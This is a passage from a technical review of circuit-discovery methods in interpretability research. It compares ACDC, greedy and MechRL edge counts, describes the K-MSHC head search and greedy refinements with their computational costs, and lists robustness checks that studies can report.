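Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others. The table below shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9 on four of the ten behaviours compared. "Greedy" builds a circuit from gradient-based edge scores, and the table gives the better of its two versions.

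| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. MechRL needed fewer edges than greedy selection on six, mostly where the behaviour depends on many edges. ACDC took about 3,400 to 20,000 model runs to find a circuit, while MechRL took about 2,500. But training MechRL took about 600,000 runs, and Khadka added about 40,000 more for each of the seven new behaviours to get the circuits in this comparison.

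The experiment does show that ranking edges by individual scores leaves out edges that matter. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in MechRL's circuits would be missing from a top-k circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

### Looking for interchangeable heads

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, want to include substitutes instead of keeping only one. They look for a small set of heads of which any ten are enough, provided that all the heads outside the set keep running. Any set of exactly ten heads meets this condition, because restoring all ten gives back the full model. The definition is therefore meaningful only with another property they list, that the model does poorly when the whole set is missing.

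Their search on Gemma-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, works as follows.

1. Ablate all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, and take as candidates the heads in the quarter of layers where this does most damage.
2. Ablate all the candidates, then restore a random half of them. Repeat this for ten random halves.
3. If the worst half misses the performance threshold, discard the heads in it. Otherwise, test smaller subsets.
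4. Stop when the worst of the sampled sets of ten heads passes the threshold.

Searching by random halves handles complements badly. When the behaviour needs both heads of an AND pair, a random half contains exactly one of them about half the time. That half fails, and the search discards an essential head.

Chowdhary and colleagues prove that the number of bad sets the search overlooks falls exponentially as it takes more samples, assuming that important and unimportant heads are clearly separated. The proof does not limit how much larger the result may be than the smallest suitable set. They measure performance by how well a simple classifier can distinguish correct from incorrect examples using the model's final activations. On arithmetic, the full model scores 0.99 and the model without the critical layers scores 0.55. A set needs to recover only a quarter of that difference to count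 as sufficient, which means a score of 0.66. The experiment has no greedy baseline, so it cannot show whether the search improves on greedy selection. The selected heads varied across 20 trials, which Chowdhary and colleagues suggest may mean that several equivalent circuits exist.

### Small changes to greedy selection

A researcher choosing among 144 heads can also fix some of greedy selection's errors without a new method. The table shows how much computation it takes to choose ten heads. Each evaluation takes one forward pass per prompt, so 1,395 evaluations on 100 prompts take 139,500 forward passes.

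| Search | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Forward greedy | 1,395 |
| One round of testing every single swap | 1,340 |
| Adding the best pair at each of five steps | 48,670 |
| All sets of ten from a shortlist of 20 heads | 184,756 |
| One round of testing every double swap | 400,995 |

*Swapping* starts from greedy's set and exchanges one chosen head for one outside the set whenever this raises the score. In the six-prompt example, greedy ends with Z and X, which cover five prompts. Exchanging Z for Y gives a set that covers all six. In the example where a set containing v always scores 2, exchanging v for an ordinary component raises the score of a ten-component set from 2 to 10. Swapping never lowers the score, so any guarantee on greedy's score still holds.

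Swapping one component at a time does not find components that are useful only together. Suppose a and b are worth 1 together and nothing apart, and greedy has chosen c and d for a score of 0.2. Replacing either c or d with a or b lowers the score to 0.1. *Adding pairs* finds a and b at the first step, but takes about 35 times as many evaluations as plain greedy. Testing all triples once, to catch heads that work only in threes, would take 487,344 evaluations.

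*Exhaustive search within a shortlist* finds the best set that the shortlist contains, so the result depends on which components the researcher shortlists. Testing each head alone and then removing each from the full model takes 288 evaluations. Removing a head reveals whether it belongs to an AND pair, and testing it alone reveals whether it belongs to an OR pair. Both tests can miss a backup name mover, because it depends on the S-inhibition heads and matters only once the main name movers are gone. Finding it requires a test such as conditional co-ablation.

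Some researchers revisit the heads they left out. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) started with a circuit that recovered 78% of a model's behaviour on off-by-one addition, then tested adding each missing head separately. Six heads raised the score individually, and adding all six brought it to 89%. A seventh head lowered the score individually, and adding it to the other six reduced the score to 82%. This method takes one evaluation per missing head, but it tests each head against the original circuit, so it does not account for overlap among the heads it adds.

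### Checks that a study can report

Most of these checks cost little compared with the search itself, and they apply to any of the methods above.

- *Top-k and random baselines.* Greedy's first step already ranks every head individually, so testing the top-k set takes one more evaluation. Testing 100 random sets of the same size takes 100. If top-k does as well as a more expensive search, the study has no evidence that accounting for interactions improved the result. Different sets are not enough to show an improvement: *BOSCH* (2026), which chooses heads that can be limited to nearby tokens, reports both how much its sets differ from those of six fixed rankings and how well the resulting models perform.
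- *Exhaustive comparison on a small pool.* Scoring every subset of ten heads takes 1,024 evaluations and shows how far greedy falls short of the best set within the pool. The earlier study of eight-head pools in Pythia-410M is an example, but a pool should also include some heads with weak individual effects, which that study's screening removed.
- *The share of negative gains.* Forward greedy computes these gains anyway. The study should also report the largest negative gain, since many tiny negative values may be noise while one large one can ruin a set.
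- *Joint and summed effects.* For ten chosen heads, this takes eleven evaluations: one for each head alone and one for all ten together. A study should repeat it on smaller groups, where opposite interactions are less likely to cancel, and specify whether it measured sufficiency or damage.
- *Stability across order and seed.* Researchers can rerun the search with a different random seed, order of components or sample of prompts, and report the overlap between the resulting sets.

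*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, repeated its circuit search five times with new seeds and data. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports how many of its circuit's connections recur across seeds and thresholds, and describes the circuit as sufficient but not necessarily minimal or unique.

Heads that recur across searches may be the ones that matter most. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits under several conditions and found that a disproportionate number of the heads common to all of them were induction heads, which are known to copy repeated sequences. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern recurred. When a head does not recur, the researcher can swap it for the head that replaced it in another run, then try the reverse swap. If the score on new prompts stays the same both ways, the two heads are probably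 substitutes. If it falls in only one direction, one of the searches probably made a poor choice.
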